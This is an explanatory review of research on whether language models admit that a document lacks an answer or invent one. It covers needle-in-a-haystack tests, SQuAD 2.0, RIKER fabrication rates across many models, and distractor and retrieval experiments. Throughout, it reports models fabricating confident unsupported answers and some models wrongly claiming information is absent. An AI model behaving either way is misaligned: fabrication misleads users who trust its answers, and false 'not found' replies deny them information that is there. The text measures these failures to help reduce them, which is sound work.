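# Whether a language model says it cannot find an answer or makes one up

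## What it means to find, miss or invent an answer

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People often ask them about material they supply themselves, such as a contract, a set of search results or a scanned page. The material may not contain the answer, or the model may miss it. In either case, the model can say that it found nothing or invent an answer, which usually reads as smoothly as a correct one.

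### The context and what the model learned in training

A model takes in text as tokens, which are short strings of characters, such as a word or part of one. Its context is everything it is given for a task, including the question and any documents, images and tool results. The context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, had a window of 4,096 tokens, and GPT-4 Turbo had one of 128,000, according to *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024). Some later models accept a million or more. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) equated 200,000 tokens with around 500 pages.

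When a language model writes a new token, it draws on earlier tokens through its attention heads, small units that number in the hundreds or thousands per model. Each head gives every earlier token a weight and carries forward information from those with high weights. To do this, it computes two lists of numbers for every token in the context: a key, which it compares with the current position to set the weight, and a value, which is the information it passes on. Recomputing keys and values at every step would be slow, so the model stores them in the key-value cache and uses that as it writes, instead of processing the document again.

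The model also stores facts from its training. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a common view that the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, hold most of this knowledge, while attention heads carry out operations such as copying words from the context into the answer.

Having two sources makes measurement harder, because a right answer does not prove that the model found it in the document. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that leading models of the time answered 35–62% of questions correctly even when the supplied passages did not hold enough information to answer them. Recall from training probably explains some of these correct answers, but many remained after the researchers excluded questions that a model could answer without any passages. Partial clues and guesses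 presumably account for some of the rest.

### Three situations and three responses

An answer is present and reached when it is in the context and the model finds and uses it. It is unreached when it is in the context but the model fails to retrieve it, and absent when it is not in the context. In each case, the model can answer correctly, answer incorrectly, or abstain, which means declining to answer because the evidence does not support an answer.

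| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Present and reached** | Successful retrieval | Misreading or faulty reasoning | False "not found" |
| **Present but unreached** | Recall from training, or luck | Usually fabrication | True report of a failed search |
| **Absent** | Recall from training, or luck | Fabrication | Correct abstention |

The wording of an abstention matters. "I could not find it" is true whether the model missed the answer or the document doesn't contain it, but "It is not in the document" is true only if the answer is absent. A lawyer who is told that a clause is not in the document will stop looking, even if it is on page 212. If the model says only that it could not find the clause, the lawyer knows it may have missed it. Someone has to know what is in the document to tell whether the model missed an answer or there was none to find, because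 the reply alone doesn't show which happened.

Even when a model is given a document, researchers need a rule for deciding whether the document contains the answer. Joren and colleagues count a context as sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. A document that says Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York is sufficient to answer where Bob was born, though no single sentence gives the answer. It would not be sufficient if it said only that his mother was born in New York. "Ali lives in Paris" does not show which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but a further sentence about a train from Paris to Marseille makes the country clear. On the researchers' 115 test cases, searching the text for the expected answer agreed with human labels 81% of the time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition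 and one example, agreed 93% of the time.

### Fabrication, and why some call it confabulation

Fabrication means giving a specific answer that nothing in the context supports, even if the answer happens to be correct. Graders differ on whether to credit a correct answer that lacks support. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a test of question answering over company documents, marks any guess from the model's own knowledge as a failure when the passages lack the answer, while Joren and colleagues credit a correct answer wherever it came from. Many experiments avoid the problem by asking about invented facts that no training data could contain.

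A model that repeats a falsehood from its document has not fabricated anything, although the result may be just as harmful. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested this case separately by replacing the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and accepting only abstention as correct. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, the altered passage would count as sufficient because it supplies an answer. Recognizing that a source is wrong is a different skill from admitting that there is no source, and a single score for "hallucination" can mix the two.

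Much of the literature uses "confabulation" for what is called fabrication above. The word comes from neurology, where it traces back to Sergei Korsakoff's descriptions of amnesic patients in the late nineteenth century, and it means false memories that a person produces with no intent to deceive. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a patient with damage to the frontal part of the brain, who gave two false answers about his family and believed both. He said he had been married for four months, when it had been 30 years. When asked how he then came to have four children, he said, falsely, that they were adopted.

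Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer "confabulation" to the more popular "hallucination", which in psychiatry means a sensory experience without a stimulus. A language model has no sensory experience. *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* objects that "confabulation" also presumes too much, namely an agent with some attitude towards the truth. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, find a likeness in observable behaviour, since both models and people who confabulate fill gaps with coherent material, but they describe the mechanisms as fundamentally different. Henry's case is therefore no evidence that a model believes what it writes, or that switching off part of a model resembles a brain injury.

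"Confabulation" is also a difficult word to use in practice because it has a second, narrower technical meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. A model that invented the same treaty name on every run would still be fabricating, but its answer would not meet this definition.

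### The needle in a haystack

The best-known test of retrieval from context is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester inserts one unrelated sentence (the needle) into a long text (the haystack) and asks the model a question whose answer is only in the needle. In one much-used version, the needle is that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. The tester repeats this with different text lengths and needle positions, and plots accuracy on a grid.

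Kamradt's slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, report results for two models. GPT-4 was tested at 15 text lengths, up to 128,000 tokens, with the needle at 15 depths in each. Its recall began to decline in the longer texts when the needle was between 10% and 50% of the way down. Claude 2.1 was tested at 35 lengths, up to 200,000 tokens, and 35 depths, and it became steadily less accurate as the text got longer. Later models have come close to perfect scores, but Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) points out that the classic version of the test mostly requires matching words in the question to the same words in the needle. That is easier than answering most real questions about documents.

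A more basic limit of the test, for this report, is that the needle is always there. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) uses a typical modern version, in which the needle is a "magic word" made of random characters. A reply scores 1 if it contains the exact string and 0 otherwise. A model that replies "I could not find a magic word" and a model that makes one up both get 0. Some versions also push the model towards answering. The prompt in *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* (2025) ends with the opening words of the answer, up to "is", so the natural continuation is a number.

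Scoring answers only as right or wrong can make a model's reluctance to answer look like poor memory. In a test by its developer, Anthropic, Claude 2.1 answered only 27% of questions about a single out-of-place sentence in a long text. When Anthropic started the model's reply with a line announcing the most relevant sentence in the context, the score rose to 98%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context prompt hack shows the weirdness of LLMs* attributed the earlier failures to reluctance to answer from one sentence that did not fit its surroundings. That seems right, because the added line gave the model no new information about the answer. The model could already find most of the answers it had failed to give.

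### What answerable questions cannot show

Suppose someone asks two models the same 100 questions about a long report. The report contains the answers to 60 of them and nothing about the other 40.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| **60 answerable questions** | | |
| Right answer | 54 | 54 |
| Wrong answer | 3 | 3 |
| Abstention | 3 | 3 |
| **40 unanswerable questions** | | |
| Abstention | 38 | 20 |
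| Fabrication | 2 | 20 |

Models A and B are both 90% accurate on the answerable questions, so testing them on more of these would not separate them. On the unanswerable questions, A fabricates an answer 5% of the time and B 50%. A user who cannot tell in advance which questions are answerable will notice the difference quickly, because 54 of A's 59 answers are right (92%), compared with 54 of B's 77 (70%). B's abstentions are also slightly less informative. When A reports finding nothing, the answer is absent in 38 of 41 cases, compared with 20 of 23 for B.

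Models that are about equally good at finding answers can differ widely in how often they invent them. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) compared two freely downloadable models, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B, on documents totalling about 32,000 tokens. When a single document held the answer, GLM answered 91.5% of the questions correctly and Llama 90.2%. When a question was about something not in the documents, GLM fabricated an answer 3.4% of the time and Llama 49.5%.

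The fabrication rate is not enough by itself, because a model that abstained on every question would score zero, the best possible result. A test needs both answerable and unanswerable questions, and must report the results for each separately.

### SQuAD 2.0

Researchers had seen the problem before today's chatbots existed. In the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, programs had to mark the words in a Wikipedia paragraph that answered a question, and by 2018 the best programs were beating the human benchmark on exact matches. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) argued in *Know What You Don't Know* that this was partly because every question was guaranteed to have an answer in its paragraph. A program could pick the words that looked most related to the question without checking whether the paragraph supported them as an answer.

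Their new version, SQuAD 2.0, added 53,775 unanswerable questions. Paid workers wrote each question to fit the topic of a paragraph, which had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. One paragraph lists conservation laws, including a 1937 treaty on whale hunting, which it does not name, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty. "Bald Eagle Protection Act" would be a wrong answer, and also a fabrication in the sense above, because the words appear in the paragraph but nothing there supports them as the answer.

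Programs at the time learned to estimate the probability that a question had no answer, and they abstained when the estimate passed a threshold. The best program scored 66.3 on F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit for overlapping words. People scored 89.5. The best program's design had scored 85.8 on the old version of the test. A program that always abstained would have scored 48.9, because about 49% of the test questions were unanswerable. When programs answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the tempting phrase that the question writer had in mind, and the same was true of people.

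When Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 100 of the questions labeled "unanswerable" by hand, they found that seven had answers. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) also points out that the unanswerable questions have no matching answerable versions, so if a program abstains on one question and answers another, the wording may be the cause.

Some newer tests therefore use matched pairs. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gives a model each multiple-choice question twice, both times with an option to abstain. The first version includes the correct answer, and the second replaces it with another wrong option. Abstaining on the first version counts as false abstention, and choosing any wrong option on the second counts as false commitment. Since the question stays the same, a change in the model's behaviour can be traced to the missing answer.

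## Long documents: 35 models asked about things that are not there

Even in SQuAD 2.0, where each question concerns a single paragraph, some of the "unanswerable" questions turned out to have answers. Confirming that a fact is missing from several hundred leases and staff reports would be much harder. Roig, a researcher at Kamiwaza AI, avoids the problem by deciding on the facts first and producing the documents from them. The 2026 study that compared GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B used this method to test 35 models and processed 172 billion tokens.

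### Documents made from a database

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) describes the method, RIKER. A program fills a database with invented people, companies, properties and dates. The database records who rents what from whom, at what price, and which optional clauses each lease contains. Without using a language model, the program then inserts these records into templates for commercial leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. The templates vary in tone, section order and standard wording. People keep the same roles across documents, so an agent who closed a lease in one may be evaluated in another. The model under test receives the whole collection in its context, with no search engine to narrow it down.

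The answer to about half of the questions is in one document, for example the monthly rent in a particular lease. A model's grounding score is the share of these questions it answers correctly. Other questions, such as how many leases a landlord has, require several documents.

The remaining questions test whether the model makes up answers. Some are about a lease between parties who appear nowhere in the collection. The program picks their names from the unused part of the pool that supplied the real names, so they look plausible but are certain to be absent. Others are about a detail missing from a real lease, such as the pet deposit when the lease has no pet clause. The correct reply is "Unknown" for a nonexistent party and "N/A" for a missing clause, or similar wording. A program can mark the replies because the database holds every answer.

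A model's fabrication rate is the share of probes it gets wrong. Copying the rent from a real lease between people with similar names counts as a wrong answer.

### How often the models fabricated

All 35 models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. They have between 1 billion and 480 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Roig tested them with contexts of 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, at four temperatures, and ran each combination eight times. Switching between makes of chip changed overall accuracy by less than a percentage point in most comparisons.

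The headline figures give each model's lowest fabrication rate at each length, across all temperatures tested. This makes the models look slightly better than they would in practice, since a user would not know the best temperature in advance. At 32K, GLM 4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did best and fabricated on 1.19% of probes. The median model fabricated on about 25%, and the worst, IBM's Granite 4.0 H Tiny, on 78%. Seven of the 35 models stayed below 10% at 32K, five of 26 at 128K, and none of 11 at 200K.

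The 200K result is weaker than it sounds because only models with long enough context windows could be tested, which excluded five of the seven that had stayed below 10% at 32K, including GLM 4.5. The 11 models tested at all three lengths give a fairer comparison. Their median fabrication rate was 23% at 32K, 22% at 128K and 41% at 200K, so almost all of the increase came between 128K and 200K. All 11 fabricated more at 200K than at 32K, although the rate for the smallest, Qwen3 4B, rose by less than a percentage point.

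| Best-case fabrication rate | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | 43.1% | 34.4% | not tested |

A model's fabrication rate on shorter documents can be a poor guide to its rate on longer ones. GLM 4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Next 80B had the same rate at 32K but were far apart at 200K. GLM 4.7 is an even stronger example. It fabricated less at 128K than at 32K, but at 200K it fabricated on almost half of the probes.

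A few weak models fabricated less at 128K than at 32K. The fabrication rates of Llama 3.1 8B and Granite 4.0 H Small each fell by about eight points, but their overall accuracy also fell by about ten points. A model that replied "Unknown" more often to every question would produce the same pattern. Llama 3.2 1B's fabrication rate fell further, from 47% to 28%, but it had found only 15% of the facts at 32K, so its abstentions are very weak evidence of what the documents contain.

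The exact percentages are uncertain. Qwen3 Next 80B fabricated on 40.9% of probes at 32K in Roig's first RIKER study and on 7.0% in the later one, but the first figure came from about 11 probes, which is too few to be reliable. A larger test in the first study, with 150 probes in each of four question sets, also gave different rates from the later study. At 128K, DeepSeek V3.1's rate fell from 17.3% in that test to 7.4% in the later study, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 38.8% to 56.7%. The software that runs a model may also affect the rate. At 32K and temperature 0, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated on 14.4% of probes on AMD chips and 6.4% on Nvidia chips, and Roig suspects that different versions of that software caused the gap. GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate at 128K in both studies, so the large differences between models look more reliable than any single percentage.

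### Finding a fact and admitting there is none

Llama 3.1 70B found 90% of the facts but fabricated on half of the probes. Llama 4 Maverick showed a similar pattern. At 32K, it found 96.7% of the facts, slightly more than GLM 4.6 (94.8%), but fabricated four times as often as GLM 4.6.

Finding facts and avoiding fabrication are still related. All seven models that fabricated on fewer than 10% of probes at 32K found more than 91% of the facts. Perhaps a model has to search a long context well before it can tell that something is missing, though many models that search well make up answers anyway.

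A model's size is a poor guide to how often it fabricates answers. The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters fabricated on 40%, 50% and 27% of probes at 32K. Roig concludes that resistance to fabrication comes mostly from training. That is plausible, but the study compared finished models and did not vary their training.

### Temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0, the model always chooses the highest-scoring token, and at higher settings it sometimes chooses a less likely one. People often recommend 0 for factual work.

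Roig argues that this advice can increase fabrication. Across 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, a higher temperature had the lowest fabrication rate in 48, or 53%. But the study tested three higher temperatures, so if temperature made no difference, one of them would have the lowest rate about 75% of the time. If anything, the counts favour temperature 0, which had the lowest fabrication rate in 47% of combinations, almost twice the 25% expected by chance, and the highest overall accuracy in 60%.

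Temperature has only a small effect on overall accuracy. At 32K, a typical model's accuracy varied by about two points between its best and worst temperatures, while the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart.

A better argument against temperature 0 is that models can get stuck, generating text until they reach the output limit. The resulting reply is useless, though nobody will mistake it for an answer. This happened in 14% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies at 128K and temperature 0, compared with 2% at temperature 1. For GLM 4.7 at 200K, the rate fell from 2.6% to 0.05%. Roig's explanation is that once a repeated phrase becomes the most likely continuation, a model that always takes the most likely token cannot leave the loop.

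Loops do not explain the collapse of GLM 4.6. In the first study, Roig raised the model's temperature at 200K from 0.4 to 1.0, which cut the number of stuck replies from 184 to 4, but its overall accuracy fell from 37% to 27%.

### Length without the extra documents

In RIKER, longer contexts also contain more similar documents. The first study's 32K collection had 110 documents, including 10 leases, and its 200K collection had 637, including 60 leases. A model asked about a nonexistent lease at 200K therefore had six times as many real leases to confuse it with. Passages that resemble an answer cause errors apart from any effect of length, and the results don't separate the two causes of the extra fabrication at 200K.

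Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of input length in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, and inserted filler between the facts at the start and the question at the end. The filler was essays by the programmer Paul Graham in one version and blank space in another. They also tried blocking the model's attention to the filler completely, so that it drew on exactly the same words as in the short problem, but farther apart.

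The researchers checked retrieval separately by asking the model to recite each problem word for word. With the input extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy in solving them was 24.2% lower than without the filler. Accuracy still fell when the researchers blocked the filler. A gap of 30,000 blocked tokens lowered the same model's accuracy by 20 to 50 points, depending on the task, and Mistral 7B's by 8 to 34.

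The closed models mostly lost fewer points, although the researchers tested them only with blank space. GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points, and Gemini 2.0 improved on one set of arithmetic problems. A Claude model lost 68 points on the multiple-choice questions but no more than about six on anything else. This drop looks more like a peculiarity of that model and task than a general effect of length.

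Du and colleagues counted right answers, not abstentions, but one of their examples is a false "not found". The problem states that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1 and that x3 is x2 plus 46, and asks for x3. Given the short version, the model answered 146. With 25,000 blank spaces before the question, it worked out that x2 was 100, but three steps later it wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and so could not determine x3. It had already retrieved everything it needed, and the blank spaces contained nothing to distract it.

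One example is not enough to estimate a rate, but it does mean that length can lead a model to abstain wrongly as well as to invent answers. Padding Roig's 32K collection with blank space up to 200K and repeating the same probes would separate the effect of length from that of the extra leases.

### Closed models, and models that reason first

Roig ran the experiments around the end of 2025 and tested no closed models. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* (Lewis, 2026) reports results for 91 models and settings, including several of OpenAI's closed models. Lewis works for Signal65, an advisory firm that is a partner of Kamiwaza AI and provided the hardware for the earlier studies, so this is an extension of the same project, not an independent check.

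By June 2026, however, 18 of the 54 models and settings that Lewis tested at 200K fabricated on fewer than 10% of probes, and three fabricated on fewer than 1%.

Many of these models can reason, or write out intermediate steps, before they answer. Lewis ran several with reasoning both on and off. In the table, "facts found" is accuracy on questions whose answer is in a single document.

| Model and setting | Facts found, 32K | Fabrication, 32K | Fabrication, 128K | Fabrication, 200K |
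|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B, reasoning | 99.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 97.1% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 98.4% | 15.9% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, medium reasoning | 95.5% | 18.5% | 18.0% | 16.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super, reasoning | 94.6% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super, no reasoning | 92.5% | 69.9% | 80.4% | 86.8% |
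| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning | 99.7% | 28.4% | 27.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, no reasoning | 99.1% | 14.4% | 12.8% | 15.2% |

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super found almost as many facts without reasoning as with it, but its fabrication rate at 32K rose from 2% with reasoning to 70% without it. The model's size was the same in both modes, so it cannot explain the difference, and neither can its ability to find facts. Writing out the steps may help a model detect that no lease matches the names in the question before it gives a figure.

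Reasoning does not always reduce fabrication, however. It doubled the fabrication rate of Qwen3.6 27B. With reasoning on, that model found 99.7% of the facts at 32K and 97.2% at 200K, the highest scores of any model at those lengths, but it fabricated on about three probes in ten. GPT-5.4 Mini fabricated on 18.5% of probes at 32K with medium reasoning and on 20.9% with high.

Longer documents no longer make the better models fabricate much more. When they reasoned first, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 397B fabricated no more often at 200K than at 32K. Across all the models, Lewis found that average accuracy on the probes fell by 9.8% between 32K and 200K, compared with 25.6% for questions that require combining documents. Some models still get much worse with length, and GLM 4.6 again fabricated on about 70% of probes at 200K.

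The closed models Lewis tested all come from OpenAI. *SAGE-QA* (2026) tested Claude and Gemini on the short Wikipedia passages of SQuAD 2.0. Claude answered 8.5% of the questions that the dataset marks as unanswerable, and Gemini answered 11.3%. Three open-weight models answered between 29% and 51% of them before any further training.

Claude's and Gemini's rates on SQuAD 2.0 are higher than GPT-5.4's on documents hundreds of times longer, but that does not mean they are worse models. Each SQuAD 2.0 passage contains a tempting wrong answer. If Rajpurkar and colleagues' hand check is representative, around 7% of the "unanswerable" questions do have answers, and a perfect model would give them. Much of Claude's 8.5% may therefore not be fabrication.

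### What a model writes when it misses a fact

When the answer is in the documents, a model can fail by replying "Unknown", a false "not found", or by giving a wrong answer, such as the rent from the wrong lease. Neither Roig nor Lewis separates these failures, which lower the grounding score by the same amount. Some grounding questions also ask about optional clauses, where "N/A" can be the right answer, so some correct replies also report that something is absent.

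This gap in the data matters more as models get better at the probes. At 200K, GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning failed on 0.7% of probes but on 7.9% of questions whose answer was in a single document. If most of those failures were "Unknown", its users mainly risk being told a fact is missing when it is there. But if most were specific figures, the model gives unsupported answers far more often than its score on the probes suggests.

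The probes cannot show whether a model that misses a fact failed to find the lease or retrieved the wrong one. Failing to find a lease may leave a model in much the same position as when the lease does not exist, and then a model that abstains on absent leases should also abstain on most of those it misses. But a model that has retrieved the wrong lease has a figure it can give as an answer.

At 32K, reasoning cut GPT-5.4's fabrication by 14 points and also lowered the share of facts it found, from 98.4% to 97.1%. This is weak evidence that reasoning made the model more willing to say "Unknown" to everything. With reasoning, Qwen3.6 27B instead fabricated more and found more facts. But the changes in facts found are only about a point, which is too small to rely on.

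*SAGE-QA* distinguishes wrong answers from abstentions, but only for short passages, where answers are easier to find. When the open-weight models failed on answerable questions before further training, they mostly gave an answer that did not match the expected one rather than abstaining. Some of those answers were probably correct, because the test compares wording and can reject a paraphrase. The same comparison may be possible for long documents without new runs, because Roig plans to release every model's raw replies, and the failures that read "Unknown" could then be counted.

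## Passages that come close to the answer without giving it

When a model misses the lease it needs, it may give a figure from a similar one. Roig's tests could not isolate the effect of similar leases, because the longer collections also contained more of them. Other researchers have varied similar passages directly, either by placing them beside the correct answer or by removing the answer and leaving them in the context.

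A passage that resembles the answer or its topic but does not answer the question is usually called a distractor. Blank space and essays on another subject are irrelevant text, not distractors.

### Near misses beside the true answer

*Context Rot*, a July 2025 report by Chroma, includes a distractor test of 18 models. The question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", and the needle, the passage with the answer, gave the advice to write every week. The researchers wrote four distractors, each wrong in one detail. One gives the best tip from a college professor, another gives the classmate's worst advice, and a third gives advice from a high school classmate. In the fourth, the writer no longer thinks the classmate's advice was the best.

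The researchers tested each model with the needle alone, with one distractor, and with all four, in texts of different lengths. They had first checked that the surrounding text did not answer the question. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop in accuracy grew as the text got longer. Two of the four distractors appeared in wrong answers more often than the others.

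Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to abstain when uncertain, stating that they could find no answer. OpenAI's GPT models had the highest fabrication rates and often gave confident wrong answers. Claude's abstentions were false "not founds", since the needle was always in the text. They would still be better for a user than confident wrong answers, because they give the user a reason to look again.

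Chroma sells software that reduces how much a model has to read by picking out relevant passages, so it benefits from evidence that long contexts cause errors. But it published its code, which lets others repeat the test. Newer models have replaced the ones it tested, so the comparison between Claude and GPT may no longer hold.

### How similar passages compete for attention

Part of the explanation may lie in how an attention head sets the weights of earlier tokens. A formula called softmax turns the head's scores for them into shares that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the result by the total for all the scores. Suppose that the answer scores d points more than each of N distractors, and treat each passage as a single item. The answer's share of the attention is then

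1 / (1 + N·e^(−d))

| Number of distractors | Answer's share, lead of 10 | Answer's share, lead of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 88% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 42% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 18% | under 0.01% |

If the answer's attention score is 10 higher than each distractor's, the answer keeps nearly all of the attention even against 1,000 distractors. With a lead of 2, it gets 65% against four distractors, the number in Chroma's test, and less than half against ten. To keep exactly half against N distractors, the lead has to equal the natural logarithm of N, which is 4.6 for 100 distractors and 9.2 for 10,000. A few close look-alikes can therefore do more harm than thousands of irrelevant sentences, which score far lower.

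Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, drop the assumption that all distractors score the same. If the scores vary at random, a single high-scoring distractor is enough to take attention away from the answer. The highest distractor score is likely to rise as distractors are added, so any fixed lead the answer has eventually becomes too small. For normally distributed scores, they prove that the lead must grow at least as fast as √(2 ln N) standard deviations, where N is the number of distractors. That is roughly 3.0 standard deviations for 100 distractors and 4.3 for 10,000.

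Scores in the two small models examined did not follow a normal distribution. The highest distractor scores in Llama 3 8B were still within 7% of the formula's prediction. In Gemma 3 4B, the highest distractor scores were close to the prediction in two tests and about 50% above it in a third.

An attention share doesn't measure the chance of a correct answer, because other heads or later layers may recover a fact that received little attention in one head. Competition for attention also can't be the only reason long contexts cause errors, since accuracy still fell when Du and colleagues blocked the filler from receiving any attention.

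### Decoys that differ only in a number

In one experiment, Ghaffari and colleagues hid a sentence giving a random secret code among 50 other sentences and asked Gemma 3 4B for the code. They then replaced some of the 50 with decoys that were identical to the real sentence except for the code. They ran only 15 trials at each setting, so one more correct reply would raise accuracy by almost seven percentage points. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of choosing one of the codes at random.

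| Decoys among the 50 sentences | Gemma's accuracy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 7% | 17% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% |
| 50 | 0% | 2% |

The researchers emphasize how few decoys it takes to cause most of the drop in performance. But Gemma did about as well as random choice, and it is hard to see how it could have done better. If the sentences differ only in the number, nothing in the text marks one code as the real one. The answer then has no advantage over the decoys, so d is zero and the formula above gives it a share of 1/(1 + N), the same as random choice. The experiment tests what a model does with a document that contradicts itself, and the best reply would be to report the conflict. Some of Gemma's failed replies did list several codes or comment on how sure it was, but the researchers did not count them.

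A small difference in wording prevented the errors. When the other sentences gave a "backup code" in the same format, Gemma found the secret code every time, even among 100 such sentences. Up to 400 sentences of unrelated filler also caused no errors.

Another of their experiments gave the models a fair way to tell the records apart. Each context held 300 short records, about 20,000 tokens, and a typical question asked for the castle of Stannis Baratheon, a character in *A Song of Ice and Fire*. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 answered every question correctly when the other records were about unrelated objects. When every record used the same sentence pattern for a different character, Claude's accuracy fell to 89% (four errors in 36 replies) and GPT-4.1's to 97% (two in 60). Only Claude's drop was statistically significant. About a third of Claude's calls failed for technical reasons, which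 may have removed some of the harder cases.

Records about characters who shared the correct character's surname led to fewer errors than expected. When given records about other Baratheons, Claude made no errors and GPT-4.1 made one. The researchers suggest that the first name was enough for the models to tell the characters apart.

In a test of GPT-4o, researchers put one target fact and several decoys into text from a novel and ran ten trials at each of four lengths. GPT-4o made no errors with 100 surrounding sentences and two errors in ten trials at each of 300, 500 and 1,000. It never abstained. All six wrong answers were decoy values from the text, so a grader looking for invented numbers would have missed them.

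One remedy is to remove distractors before the model reads the text. Ghaffari and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 questions that each needed two Wikipedia passages, first with a whole collection of up to 512,000 tokens and then with only the 16 passages that a keyword search ranked highest. At the longest length, GPT-4.1 answered 71% of the questions correctly from the short selection and 60% from the full collection when the search kept both needed passages. But the search dropped at least one needed passage for 21 of the 100 questions, and overall accuracy hardly changed, at 59% with the search and 57% without it.

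### Passages that lack the answer

For those 21 questions, the search had left out evidence that was in the original collection. The same can happen with any question in the many products that use retrieval-augmented generation, which search a collection of documents and give the model only the best matches. The matches are usually on the right topic, whether or not they contain the answer.

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, by two of Joren's co-authors (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), gives the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its code. A passage that lists common causes of the error is relevant but insufficient, because it doesn't mention the laboratory, CERN.

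Joren and colleagues sorted models' replies, given with and without retrieved passages, into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Adding passages made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 34% to 31%. The models date from 2024, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

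Some of that decline is desirable, because a model should stop abstaining when the retrieved passages contain the answer. It is a problem when the passages don't contain enough information to answer the question. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no passages and to 66.1% with insufficient ones. The second figure covers only questions for which the search didn't find enough information. These may be harder than average, which could explain part of the increase.

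Retrieval overall did not have this effect on every model. Joren and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on two sets of questions that often require several facts, with sufficient and insufficient passages mixed.

| Wrong answers | Without passages | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MuSiQue | 20.8% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 24.2% | 22.8% |
| Mistral 7B, MuSiQue | 63.6% | 59.4% |
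| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 60.4% | 44.2% |

Correct answers became more common in all four comparisons, and wrong answers became more common in only one. The problems with insufficient passages are therefore not a reason to avoid retrieval.

Explicitly telling models to admit that the answer is missing did not solve the problem either. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite passages from ten sets of questions so that the passages no longer supported the answer. One question was whether more Dallas commuters carpooled or used transit in 2009, but the passage gave both figures only for 2015. The prompt for the tested models included instructions to use only the passage and to answer "unknown" if it did not contain the information.

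All 18 models did worse on the rewritten passages than on the originals, by 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium answered 75.8% of questions correctly from the original passages, close to the best model's 80.1%, but replied "unknown" for only 7.4% of the rewritten passages. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family.

Asking for a step-by-step explanation raised the scores, and the best model reached 71.8%. However, the prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, so the explanation could not have guided the first answer. Ming and colleagues also gave credit to any reply that contained "unknown", and a longer reply has more chances to include the word, so some of the improvement may come from the scoring.

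### Detecting a flaw and naming it

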